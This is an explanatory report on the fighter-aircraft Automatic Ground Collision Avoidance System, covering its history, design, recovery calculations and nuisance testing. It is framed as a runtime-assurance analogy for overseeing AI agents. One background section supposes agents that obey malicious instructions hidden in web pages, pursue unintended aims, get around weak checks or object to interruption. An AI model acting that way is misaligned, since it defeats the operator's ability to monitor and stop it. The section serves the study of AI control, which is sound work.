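# Automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft and what it implies for overriding AI agents

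## Ground collisions, runtime assurance and AI agents: the background

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that steers a fighter aircraft away from the ground when its pilot is about to fly into it. It predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain, takes control at the last moment, rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then gives control back. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over about thirty years. The US Air Force has used it on the F-16 since 2014 and on the F-35 since 2019.

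Companies now let AI models act on their own, and they want automatic checks that can stop a model before it does damage. Auto GCAS is a relevant example because it is such a check and has a long service record, though it supervises trained pilots.

### Controlled flight into terrain

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent one kind of accident, controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Lyons, Ho and colleagues define CFIT as the collision of a properly functioning aircraft with terrain because the pilot is unaware of the danger, or unable to avoid it, until it is too late. The aircraft would have cleared the terrain if someone had moved the controls in time.

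The usual causes of ground collisions are distraction, spatial disorientation and loss of consciousness. A distracted pilot may be busy with the radar, or too intent on a target to keep track of height. Spatial disorientation is a false sense of which way is up. Without a visible horizon, a steady banked turn feels the same to the inner ear as level flight, and a pilot can descend steeply without feeling anything wrong. Loss of consciousness comes from the high acceleration of a hard turn, which drains blood from the head. The pilot faints for several seconds, in an aircraft that may be travelling at 200 metres per second. The Air Force Research Laboratory also lists target fixation and task saturation (more work than one person can attend to), but both are failures of attention and fit under distraction.

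*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes 25 percent of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over forty years to controlled flight into terrain. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to it. The Air Force Research Laboratory has elsewhere put ground collisions at roughly half of all F-16 losses, but the lower figure has more support. The share of deaths is probably so much larger than the share of aircraft because pilots often have time to eject after an engine failure but see no reason to eject if they don't know they are about to hit the ground.

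Air Force Magazine described two such crashes from the end of 2014. Matthew LaCourse, a retired lieutenant colonel working as a contract pilot, became disoriented during an intercept mission and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. Less than a month later, Captain William Dubois lost his bearings while approaching a base in the Middle East. Griffin and colleagues report that total flying hours and recent flying had no influence on CFIT rates, and that additional training did not prevent these accidents. An air force therefore cannot eliminate the problem through pilot selection or training, because it arises from lapses of a few seconds in people who otherwise fly well.

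### Why warnings did not solve the problem

Air forces have tried many times to prevent ground collisions by warning the pilot. The simplest device, described in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Life or Death 250 Milliseconds*, uses a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground by radio. The pilot selects a height, and a warning sounds when the aircraft drops below it. Other systems put a "pull up" cue in the pilot's head-up display or play a spoken warning. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force Research Laboratory's collision avoidance programme, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, with no change in the accident rate per flight hour.

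This is partly because a warning only works if the pilot can respond to it. An unconscious pilot can't hear it, an overloaded one may miss it, and a disoriented one may hear it and still make the wrong manoeuvre.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) concludes that nobody can design a nuisance-free ground collision warning system. Even an alert pilot who knows the situation needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and reliably begin the right recovery. The warning therefore has to come at least 2 seconds before the last instant at which the aircraft's hardest recovery would still just miss the ground. But flight tests showed that pilots regard anything more than 1.5 seconds before that instant as too early, so any warning early enough to be useful is also early enough to be a nuisance.

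The test pilots were choosing when to begin a recovery, so their choices may not apply exactly to warnings. A pilot might tolerate a slightly early tone more readily than a slightly early pull-up. The service history suggests, however, that pilots in service did not tolerate early warnings for long. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, named excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology of the time, and wrote that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or turned the systems off. Delaying the warnings to prevent this leaves pilots too little time to act on them.

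Airlines have had more success with the same approach. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reported a study in which the UK Civil Aviation Authority found seven times as many false and nuisance terrain warnings as genuine hard warnings, the kind that call for an immediate climb. Yet in a year of flight recordings the regulator judged 12 hard warnings to be genuine, and the crews reacted well within the expected time in all 12. Niedober and colleagues also credit terrain warnings with a significant reduction in CFIT accidents, followed by diminishing returns. Airlines have probably had more success because an airliner has little reason to be near the ground except around an airport, so an early warning disrupts its crew very little. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a cautious warning would go off during their ordinary work.

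An automatic recovery needs no human reaction time, so it can begin within the last 1.5 seconds, when a pilot in command of the situation would already have acted. It also works whether or not the pilot is conscious.

### From a test aircraft to the fleet

Development of Auto GCAS began in 1984 on the AFTI/F-16, a US Air Force research aircraft for testing new fighter technology. Griffin and colleagues describe the first version as a safety measure to protect the crew while they tested another automated system, the Automated Maneuvering Attack System. This version used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below and could not detect a ridge ahead. In 1992 the engineers replaced it with digital terrain elevation data, in effect a topographic map in the aircraft's computer. The software could then combine the map with the aircraft's position and velocity to predict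 an impact in any direction of flight.

For more than a decade the system remained test equipment. Niedober and colleagues recount that by 1996 the Air Force had run out of money to develop it, and the team looked for foreign partners. Sweden joined, and it had good reason to if the figures in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a page on an F-16 enthusiasts' site, are right. The page says the US Air Force was losing four or five aircraft a year to CFIT and the Swedish rate was about twice as high. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) lists Saab and the Swedish defence procurement agency among the partners, with the F-16 and Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen as candidate aircraft.

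The joint team first flew tests in 1997 to find out how early a recovery could begin without pilots objecting. In 1998 it tested a much more complete system. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) reports that these flights used an F-16D representative of production aircraft. The tests succeeded, but the fleet's computers could not run the system without new hardware, which the Air Force could not afford. Major upgrades to the F-16s, made for other reasons, removed this obstacle between 2000 and 2005.

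Work restarted after the US Secretary of Defense told the armed services in May 2003 to cut mishaps by half. A Pentagon safety council examined the options for fighters and found that it could reach the target only with Auto GCAS, because the CFIT rate had stayed the same each time warning equipment was added. The council provided $2.5 million to start a new programme, which ran from 2007 to 2010 and adapted the 1998 design to the upgraded F-16. Mark Skoog, the programme's test director at NASA, said in a 2009 interview reported by the National Guard that the team had based its tests on past fighter crashes. The team flew 103 test flights, by Air Force Magazine's count, before handing the work to the offices that manage each aircraft type.

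The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, two months before LaCourse's crash. Aircraft with digital flight controls needed only a software update. About 1,400 older F-16s around the world had analogue flight computers with no software to modify, so the laboratory had to design extra processor cards for them. The F-35 followed in July 2019, seven years ahead of plan, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2019).

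The US Navy plans to put the system on two more aircraft types, the Super Hornet and the Growler, Aviation Week reported in September 2026. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel's F-16s would also receive it and said it had saved at least 13 pilots so far, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

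### Three requirements in order of rank

The engineers derived the whole design from three requirements, which Griffin and colleagues list in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: the system must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions: the system must prevent collisions with the ground.

When two of them conflict, the higher one takes precedence. If an attempt to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from doing the mission, the system goes inactive, or "inhibits itself" in engineers' terms. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, an online explanation of the design, gives the example of a system that cannot verify the readings of its orientation sensors. It does nothing, because acting on a wrong reading might pull the aircraft into the ground.

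Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense because the system rarely has a collision to prevent. On nearly every flight the pilot is in no danger of hitting the ground, so the system can't help and can only make a mistake. Even a small chance of a wrong pull-up, repeated over many thousands of flights, could destroy more aircraft than the rescues save. The second requirement reflects what happened to the warning systems. Pilots turned off equipment that bothered them and so lost its protection.

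Because of this ranking, Auto GCAS cannot prevent some landing crashes, a limitation the designers accepted. When the pilot lowers the landing gear, the system goes into standby and will not manoeuvre. Griffin and colleagues report that several F-16 operators asked for protection during landing as well, but a study found that an automatic recovery there would be hard to integrate and had significant potential for nuisance activations (interventions by a working system that are unnecessary or too early). The recommendation was to help the pilot land instead, with selectable levels of automation. A system that never acted would satisfy the first two requirements, and most of the engineering went into finding the narrow set of situations in which Auto GCAS can meet the third without breaching them.

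### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, a more general design in which a simple, thoroughly checked monitor watches a complex or untrusted controller during operation and replaces its commands when safety is at stake. The supervised party is the primary controller, the action that the safeguard imposes is the fallback, and the switch from one to the other is a takeover. In the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller and the fallback is the roll and pull-up. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* divides the system into a monitor, a decider and a controller. The monitor predicts whether a recovery would clear the terrain, the decider checks the system for errors before it orders a takeover, and the controller flies the manoeuvre.

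Nobody can test a human pilot, or a large piece of learned software, in every situation that might arise. Runtime assurance makes this unnecessary if the monitor recognises danger in time and the fallback is safe from wherever it begins, so engineers can concentrate on checking those two much smaller parts. Both conditions are unusually easy to meet in ground collision avoidance, because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and a climb nearly always leads away from it. Later versions of the design supervise software that flies the aircraft in place of a pilot.

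### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human checking of each step. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and writes a command, for example to run a program, change a file or send a message. Other software executes the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. A long task can take hundreds of steps, many of them completed faster than a person could read them. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

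An agent is capable if it does useful work without step-by-step help. Interrupting it needlessly wastes some of that work, and an agent that can solve hard problems may also be able to get around a weak check. An agent is untrusted if its operator lacks evidence that it will behave safely, which does not mean that it is hostile. It may misunderstand an instruction, obey a malicious one hidden in a web page, or pursue an aim that its training produced and its developers never intended. The operator cannot rule these out beforehand, so the safeguard has to work even in the worst of these cases.

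The designers of Auto GCAS did not make that assumption about fighter pilots. The system supervises the pilot, but the pilot is also in charge of the aircraft and can disable the system. Engineers used pilots' own sense of danger to decide when an intervention would come too early, and the system returns control to the same pilot whose lapse triggered it. This is reasonable because the pilot is skilled, wants to survive, and often knows things about the flight that the software does not. An AI agent is also supervised, but its operator is the one in charge. The agent's objection to an interruption may be a useful correction or a symptom of the fault the safeguard is meant to catch. Before applying any of the aircraft solution to AI agents, designers have to work out which parts depend on the pilot being competent and well-meaning.

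## How the aircraft system detects a collision and recovers

Auto GCAS calculates whether a recovery begun now would still clear the terrain, and as long as it would, the system can wait to take over. It does not test the aircraft's present path, because a fighter in a dive is nearly always on a path that would hit the ground if nothing changed, and its pilot usually intends to pull out.

### One computing cycle

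The F-16's software repeats the whole calculation twelve times a second. Each cycle begins with the aircraft's position and velocity, which come from a unit that combines satellite navigation with gyroscopes and accelerometers. The software places the aircraft at that position on a stored terrain map, a grid of heights spaced about 90 metres apart that comes mainly from a Space Shuttle radar survey in February 2000. A forward-looking radar could measure the ground directly, but its transmissions could reveal the fighter to an enemy. The designers therefore chose sensors that transmit nothing (Suplisson, 2015, *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*). As a result, the system depends on its map.

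Next the software selects the terrain that the aircraft might reach. Griffin and colleagues describe the usual scan area as a fan with its narrow end just in front of the aircraft. When the aircraft turns, the fan extends further towards the inside of the turn. In a steep dive the scan area becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides this area into strips that run across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip. This reduces the terrain to a single profile of height against distance, which a computer can check quickly.

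The profile is conservative because it treats a hill at the edge of the fan as if it stood directly in the aircraft's way. In canyons, the scan picked up points on the walls and treated them as obstacles ahead, so pilots in early flight tests could not fly as low as they wanted. The engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the scan to the smallest usable shape. Suplisson notes that this reduced nuisance activations in canyons but also the protection there.

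The software then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, given its current speed, bank and dive angle. If any part of this path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain profile, the software requests a recovery from the flight control computer and sends it the angle at which the recovery should end. The flight control computer carries out the request after checking that the components that produced it are working properly.

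### The recovery manoeuvre

The aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls its nose up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal. Up to 90 degrees of bank, the roll and the pull start together. Beyond 90 degrees, the aircraft is partly upside down and a pull would steepen the dive, so it rolls first and starts to pull as it passes through 90 degrees. At low speed the wings cannot produce 5 g, so the system accounts for whatever pull is available, down to 2 g. *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) reports that the system does not move the throttle.

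Suplisson recounts a 1995 incident during a test of an automated bombing system on the AFTI/F-16 research aircraft. An undetected failure made the bombing system begin a 5 g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, with the aircraft banked at 115 degrees and rolling further over, and levelled it out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after Auto GCAS did. Engineers calculated from the flight data that with this delay the aircraft would have lost another 475 feet. The pilot alone would therefore have needed 185 feet more altitude to avoid hitting the ground.

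The pull continues until the aircraft has cleared the terrain, and the pilot then has control again. A typical activation lasts less than ten seconds. The system keeps computing afterward, so it can recover the aircraft a second time if the pilot is still unconscious and it starts to descend again. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a certification plan for civil light aircraft, lists three ways to end a recovery: the autopilot can keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, disconnect at once, or return to its state before the takeover. Leaving the autopilot on seems safest for an incapacitated pilot, but an alert pilot then has to disconnect it to regain control.

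The F-16 recovers with the same manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up, whatever the terrain. Its software calculates when to recover but doesn't search for the best way to do it, so the aircraft climbs over a peak even when turning around it would be better. This is a small disadvantage for a fighter, because it climbs so well. Suplisson considers the pull-up the best recovery over smooth ground and acceptable over rough ground. With a fixed manoeuvre, the software also has only one path to predict in each cycle, and test pilots can fly the manoeuvre repeatedly to check the prediction. The manoeuvre was already familiar to pilots, which helped them trust it.

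Suplisson's own research explored the alternative for transports, tankers and bombers. Her software searched for the gentlest control movements that would clear the terrain and triggered a recovery when even those required a control at its limit. In simulations against one mountain on the Edwards Air Force Base range, this method needed less control than a system with five fixed manoeuvres, or could wait longer before acting. However, it took a long time to compute. Gahan lists the optimal method at two updates a second, so an aircraft at 250 metres per second travels 125 metres between updates. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, judged such solutions too slow for use in flight at the time.

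### A worked example

In this example, an aircraft is 600 metres above flat ground, in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second. It takes one second to roll its wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. The example assumes constant speed, as Suplisson's model does, because the recovery is short.

During the roll the aircraft keeps descending at 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres. The height lost in the pull depends on how fast the flight path turns upwards. Let γ be the dive angle, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the pull in multiples of g. The dive angle then changes at the rate

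dγ/dt = −(g/v)(n − cos γ)

while the aircraft descends at v sin γ. Dividing the rate of descent by the rate at which the dive flattens, and integrating from the initial dive angle to level flight, gives the height lost:

Δh = (v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

With these figures Δh is about 210 metres. The roll and pull together use 335 metres, which leaves 265 metres to spare. At 125 metres per second the aircraft covers that margin in about 2.1 seconds. This is its available time, and a recovery that starts any later fails.

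The same formula gives very different results for slightly different dives, all from 600 metres and with a one-second roll:

| Speed | Dive angle | Pull | Height needed | Available time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 335 m | 2.1 s |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 234 m | 3.7 s |
| 250 m/s | 45° | 5 g | 627 m | none, already too late |
| 250 m/s | 30° | 2 g | 926 m | none, already too late |

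A fixed warning height, as used in older radar altimeter systems, cannot suit all four cases. At 600 metres, two of the aircraft can no longer avoid hitting the ground, while the slowest has almost four seconds left.

The safety buffer makes the system act before the available time reaches zero. With a 60-metre buffer, the recovery in the original dive would begin at 395 metres, with about half a second of available time left. In a shallower dive of 10 degrees at the same speed, the aircraft descends at only 43 metres per second, so the same buffer amounts to 1.4 seconds, nearly all of the 1.5 seconds that pilots tolerate. A real aircraft needs a moment to build up to 5 g, so it loses somewhat more height than the formula gives.

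### Aircraft that cannot pull hard

Transports, bombers and many drones have too little climb performance to rely on a pull-up alone. To clear a mountain, they might have to start climbing miles away, and a crew that could still easily turn aside would regard such an early takeover as a nuisance. Turning is often the better escape, particularly at low speed. Gahan gives the radius of a 2 g turn in a C-130J transport at 210 knots as 2,254 feet. A B-1 bomber in a 2 g turn at 540 knots needs 14,906 feet, because the radius grows with the square of the speed.

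*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by the FAA VAIL Project, describes a system that gives slower aircraft at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. In each cycle, the software predicts the path of every manoeuvre and does nothing while at least one would clear the terrain. When the last clear path is about to be blocked, the aircraft flies it. Engineers call this rule "last man standing".

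Under this rule the available time is that of the path that stays open longest. If the individual paths have available times T₁, T₂ and T₃, the system as a whole has

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃)

An extra path can therefore only delay a takeover, which is why additional paths reduce nuisance activations. The risk is that the system will delay a recovery the aircraft needs if it wrongly classifies even one path as open.

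The US Navy applied the same reasoning to a warning system for its F/A-18 fighters, but this system leaves the recovery to the pilot. The software compares a wings-level pull-up with a pull at the current bank angle and warns the pilot only if the aircraft would hit the ground in both cases. The Navy chose this design to reduce the nuisance warnings of an earlier system.

NASA tested an automatic three-path version in 2012 on a 58-pound drone. The software ran on a smartphone, which was on the ground sending commands by radio in 15 flights and on board in six. To fit the terrain data into a phone, the engineers replaced the grid of heights with tilted flat tiles, which reduced a world map from about 400 gigabytes to about 170 megabytes. The tiles could lie above the recorded terrain but never below it.

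Radio dropouts spoiled many of the 208 test runs, but 52 automatic recoveries gave valid results. The drone turned left in 24 of them, turned right in 26 and climbed straight ahead in only two. The team recorded no nuisance activations with all three paths available, but several highly disruptive ones when it disabled the turns. Since the aircraft and software were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the option to turn prevented nuisance activations, at least for an aircraft that climbs so weakly.

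Trombetta tested the idea on a larger aircraft, a Learjet that the research company Calspan had modified to be flown by experimental software. The Learjet flew toward simulated mountains. One version of the software had three escape paths and another had five: a straight climb, two climbing turns and two level turns. After comparing both with the optimal solution, Trombetta concluded that three paths are enough if all of them include a climb. However, his software could predict an escape properly only from straight and level flight at 310 knots.

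Gahan's later project removed that restriction with a more detailed model of the Learjet. It predicted five paths 30 seconds ahead, up to 12.5 times a second, and added a 200-foot buffer to the terrain. At the fastest update rate, the aircraft cleared the terrain in every case tested. For most of one early flight, however, the software did not return control to the pilot, who had to disconnect it. On later flights, the Learjet's own safety system often activated during the hand-back because the load on the aircraft had dropped too low. Gahan still rated the hand-back favourably and recommended it as a baseline for future systems.

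Gahan also found no tendency towards nuisance activations. But according to the flight reports, on a real low-level route at 500 feet, the software several times showed a level right turn as available when everyone on board agreed that the aircraft could not make it. The crew may have been wrong. If the software was wrong, the lack of nuisance activations is less reassuring, because a system that overestimates the aircraft's ability to escape will also rarely activate.

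Light aircraft may benefit too. LeClair and colleagues draw on 53 flights with NASA software connected to a commercially available autopilot and automatic throttle. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of past accidents and caused few nuisance activations, even though certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. Early data suggest that having several escape paths can partly make up for a weak pull. The flights also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. Tech Briefs lists successful demonstrations of similar multi-direction systems on an F-16, a small drone and a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine private aircraft.

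### Where the prediction fails

The recovery depends on an accurate terrain map. Older military terrain data combined surveys from different decades, and Suplisson cites vertical errors of hundreds of feet, in some places more than a thousand. In the 30-degree dive above, ground 300 metres higher than mapped would remove 2.4 seconds, more than the entire available time. The Shuttle survey was much more consistent because it used one method over about ten days. But it covered only the area between 60 degrees north and 56 degrees south, and its first version contained gaps and false spikes that mapmakers had to correct before Auto GCAS could use it.

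The terrain data does not include every obstacle. The Shuttle's radar often measured the tops of trees and buildings instead of the bare ground, which helps because aircraft need to avoid those too. But a survey from 2000 cannot include a tower built later, and a grid with 90 metres between points can miss a thin mast. To address this, the Navy added a separate database of man-made obstructions to a later version of its warning system, though such a database also needs regular updates.

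Engineers cover the errors they can estimate with the buffer. NASA's drone team calculated its size as

buffer = N + √(D² + P²)

where N is the uncertainty in the aircraft's position, D the uncertainty in the terrain map and P the uncertainty in the predicted path. The square root reflects the fact that the map and the prediction are unlikely to be at their worst together. If D is 30 metres and P is 40, they add 50 metres to the buffer and not 70. The navigation error counts in full.

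Researchers disagree about how accurate the model of the aircraft has to be. The drone team held that a simple model is enough and that a few test flights can supply the figures for it. Gahan disagreed, pointing out that the drone did not always follow its predicted path. One likely reason was that the commercial autopilot flying the escapes used different control rules from those in the prediction. Gahan used identical rules for both, yet his 30-second predictions still missed their accuracy target. Frequent updates probably helped, because each new prediction starts from the aircraft's actual position and discards the error built up in the last one. The F-16 has an easier task because its recovery takes only a few seconds, so errors have little time to grow.

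Wind also pushes an aircraft off its predicted path, and mountains change the wind around them. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that the drone team collected data on this effect to improve its predictions. In the Learjet, the crew entered the wind by hand before each test. On one flight, nobody noticed that the entry format had changed since the previous flight, and in the first three tests the software chose escape paths the crew did not expect. On an earlier flight, the Learjet's nose dropped below the horizon when the crew commanded a climbing right turn, and the pilots had to disconnect the software. Later in that flight, the crew found that a copy-and-paste error was sending values meant for the tail surface to the ailerons, which control roll.

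## How often and how early the system may intervene

A larger safety buffer would protect an aircraft from most of these errors, but it would also make the system take over earlier. Pilots object to takeovers that come more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

### Why needless takeovers matter more than missed crashes

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so the second requirement (do not interfere) has to take priority over the third (prevent collisions). Lyons and colleagues give the design goal as preventing up to 98 percent of the incidents in the historical record. If a system achieved that but bothered pilots so much that they turned it off for half of their flying, it would prevent 49 crashes out of 100. A system with a later trigger might prevent only 90 percent of crashes while it was on, but if pilots always left it on, it would prevent 90 out of 100. These examples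 are hypothetical, but fighter pilots did turn off the earlier warning systems, and LeClair and colleagues note that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable theirs.

A needless takeover is also more disruptive than a needless warning, which the pilot can ignore. A 5 g pull-up ends a bombing run, and it may lift the aircraft into view of an enemy the pilot was flying low to avoid.

### How test pilots set the limit

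To measure the limit, test pilots flew toward terrain in a range of conditions and began the recovery by hand when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety at that moment. Lyons and colleagues explain that the rating showed whether a pilot had accidentally started sooner or later than intended. A pilot who reported unusually high anxiety had probably waited too long, which would have made the threshold from that run misleadingly late.

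The result was the nuisance budget, the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest recovery would still clear the ground. If the system takes over within this interval, the aircraft avoids the ground and the pilot doesn't find the takeover premature. The budget is at most about 1.5 seconds. In the 30-degree dive worked through earlier, the 60-metre buffer used only half a second of it.

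Lyons and colleagues found that pilots accept a takeover if it is both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one starts early enough to work but late enough not to be a nuisance. The two conditions are linked because a gentler recovery has to start sooner. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull and 413 metres in a 3 g pull. At a descent rate of 125 metres per second, the 3 g pull would have to start 1.6 seconds earlier, which is more than the whole time budget.

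Lyons and colleagues conclude that the same timing condition applies to all aircraft, because the hardest recovery already reflects what a given aircraft can do. They also found that pilots add a margin when they are unsure, for example in turbulence or poor visibility. An intervention timed to suit a confident pilot on a clear day should therefore rarely seem too early to a pilot in cloud.

Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot who helped develop the system, described the 1.5 seconds slightly differently to Aviation Today. He called it the last point at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash, so the system can treat a lack of reaction by then as an emergency. The comfort tests measured when pilots chose to pull up, which is earlier than the last moment when pulling up would work, so a bold pilot who planned to recover with one second left would survive without help. On either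 account, a pilot who knows where the ground is will normally pull up before the system does.

### Time instead of height

Earlier attempts to define a nuisance used height above the ground. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016), a handbook from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, shows why height is a poor measure. Under a common rule among fighter pilots, the steepest safe dive angle in degrees is the height in feet divided by 100, so a pilot at 4,500 feet may dive at up to 45 degrees. Gray applied the rule to three aircraft pulling out of a vertical dive at 5 g. A small aerobatic aircraft at 180 knots levelled out with far more height than it needed. A fighter at 0.9 times the speed of sound had some height to spare, but the third aircraft, at 1.6 times the speed of sound, hit the ground while still descending at 63 degrees.

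In 2009 the test pilot David Cooley died when his F-22 failed to pull out of a supersonic dive. His colleagues at Edwards Air Force Base then worked out that a 9 g recovery from a vertical dive at 1.6 times the speed of sound takes about 13,000 feet of altitude. According to Gray, most of them were surprised, because their intuition came from decades in slower aircraft.

A limit in seconds avoids this problem because the calculation behind it already includes speed, dive angle and the strength of the pull. The team testing ground collision avoidance on the F-16 in the mid-1990s had used available time in this way, to grade how dangerous each test run was. After Cooley's death, the test centre adopted a similar measure for all its test dives and named it the time safety margin. LeClair and colleagues give the risk bands that Air Force testers generally accept:

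| Available time | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than 8 seconds | Routine, low risk |
| 4 to 8 seconds | Risk not substantially higher |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | Medium risk |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | High risk |
| Less than 1.5 seconds | Acceptable only with a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery |

Auto GCAS therefore acts only when an aircraft is already in the band where testers no longer rely on a person to recover it. This band's agreement with the nuisance budget is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Gray traces the boundaries at 4, 2.5 and 1.5 seconds to the F-16 collision avoidance tests themselves. The test team based those boundaries on research into human reaction time. Only the 8-second boundary came from elsewhere, after a review of training programmes. LeClair and colleagues add that the "high risk" band assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, which nobody has validated statistically.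 They also note that the bands describe attentive test crews in planned dives.

Available time can also mislead when a dive is still getting steeper, because it may then fall by more than one second for every second that passes. Gray's example is the split-S, in which the pilot rolls upside down and pulls through a half loop towards the ground. A short delay at the wrong moment can use up most of the margin. Auto GCAS is less exposed to this because it repeats its calculation twelve times a second. In the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook*, Demsher (2025) still accepts the time safety margin as a measure of risk for planned test dives, but tells safety reviewers not to rely on it alone and to examine the assumptions behind it and the complexity of the manoeuvre.

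### The F-16 tests of 2009 and 2010

*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing on the test plan, describes how the team that prepared Auto GCAS for the fleet used available time to keep its own crews safe. The team simulated every run over smooth terrain before flying it. The first runs left the crew at least four seconds to recover by hand if the automatic recovery failed to start. For runs that copied real accidents, the team then reduced this margin to three seconds, two and finally 1.5, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort threshold. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum and dives of up to 90 degrees, with the aircraft upright or inverted.

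Nuisance testing included structured and unstructured blocks of flights, and an operational assessment examined how the system affected realistic missions. It needed its own flights because flying at a mountain shows only that the system acts when it should. To test whether the system stays inactive when it should, pilots have to fly low and aggressively without intending to trigger it.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in just over 141 flight hours. That is about eleven an hour, so the crews must have deliberately provoked nearly all of them. On the last of the 103 flights, the aircraft flew low from Edwards to Death Valley and among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to test whether the system would activate needlessly. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer who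 had worked on the design since 1989, was on board and recalled that it never did, even when the aircraft flew low enough to stir up desert dust.

This account is good evidence that a pilot can fly an F-16 very low without triggering the system, even in the kind of canyon country that had caused trouble in earlier tests. It is weaker evidence of how often nuisance activations occur, because it covers one flight and comes from one of the designers. The announcement gives no nuisance rate for the whole programme. Even if there had been no nuisance activations in all 141 hours, the upper 95 percent confidence limit would still be one every 47 hours.

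### A light-aircraft version near a busy airport

A light-aircraft version has been tested on much more data, with far worse results. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025), Hook, Urban and colleagues at the University of Tulsa evaluated NASA software tuned for the Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft that many flight schools use. They replayed recordings of real flights through the software and counted how often it would have taken over. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the work.

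The recordings came from ADS-B, a system that aircraft use to broadcast their position, height and speed about once a second. The researchers used flights by Cessna 172s near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County from January to April 2021. The broadcasts do not include the bank angle, so they estimated it from how quickly each aircraft was turning and climbing or descending. They filled in the values between broadcasts with smooth curves and split a flight wherever more than 30 seconds of data were missing. This left 8,241 flight segments totaling 3,377 hours.

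The software would have taken over 6,757 times, or twice an hour. It would have activated at least once in 34 percent of the segments, exactly once in about 19 percent, and five or more times in just over 4 percent.

Most activations happened near runways, although the software already had a feature meant to prevent them. The software stores a rectangle around each recorded runway in the United States and does not intervene while the aircraft is inside one. The researchers ran the March flights with and without this feature and found that it cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and the share of affected segments from 60 percent to 34 percent. Most of the remaining activations happened just outside a rectangle.

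Hook and colleagues identified several causes:

- **Touch-and-go landings.** Pilots in training land and take off again without stopping, then circle round and repeat. They are already low when they line up with the runway, before they enter the rectangle, so the software can activate at the same spot on every circuit.
- **Position errors.** Noise in the satellite navigation data sometimes placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it.
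- **Landings away from runways.** One pilot practised emergency landings where the software had no runway on record. The researchers judged several of these activations to be warranted.
- **False heights.** In fewer than 1 percent of cases, the recorded height dropped to nearly zero within seconds because the broadcast itself was wrong.

The evaluation's summary overstates the problem by describing all the affected flights as having "unrequired" activations. Some activations were warranted, and others came from bad data. The replay also left out wind. But the touch-and-go activations reflect a real weakness, which the F-16's system avoids by going into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear. Nearly all Cessna 172s have fixed gear, so the software has to infer from the aircraft's position that the pilot means to land. A wrong inference is dangerous as well as annoying, because an automatic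 manoeuvre during a landing could itself cause an accident.

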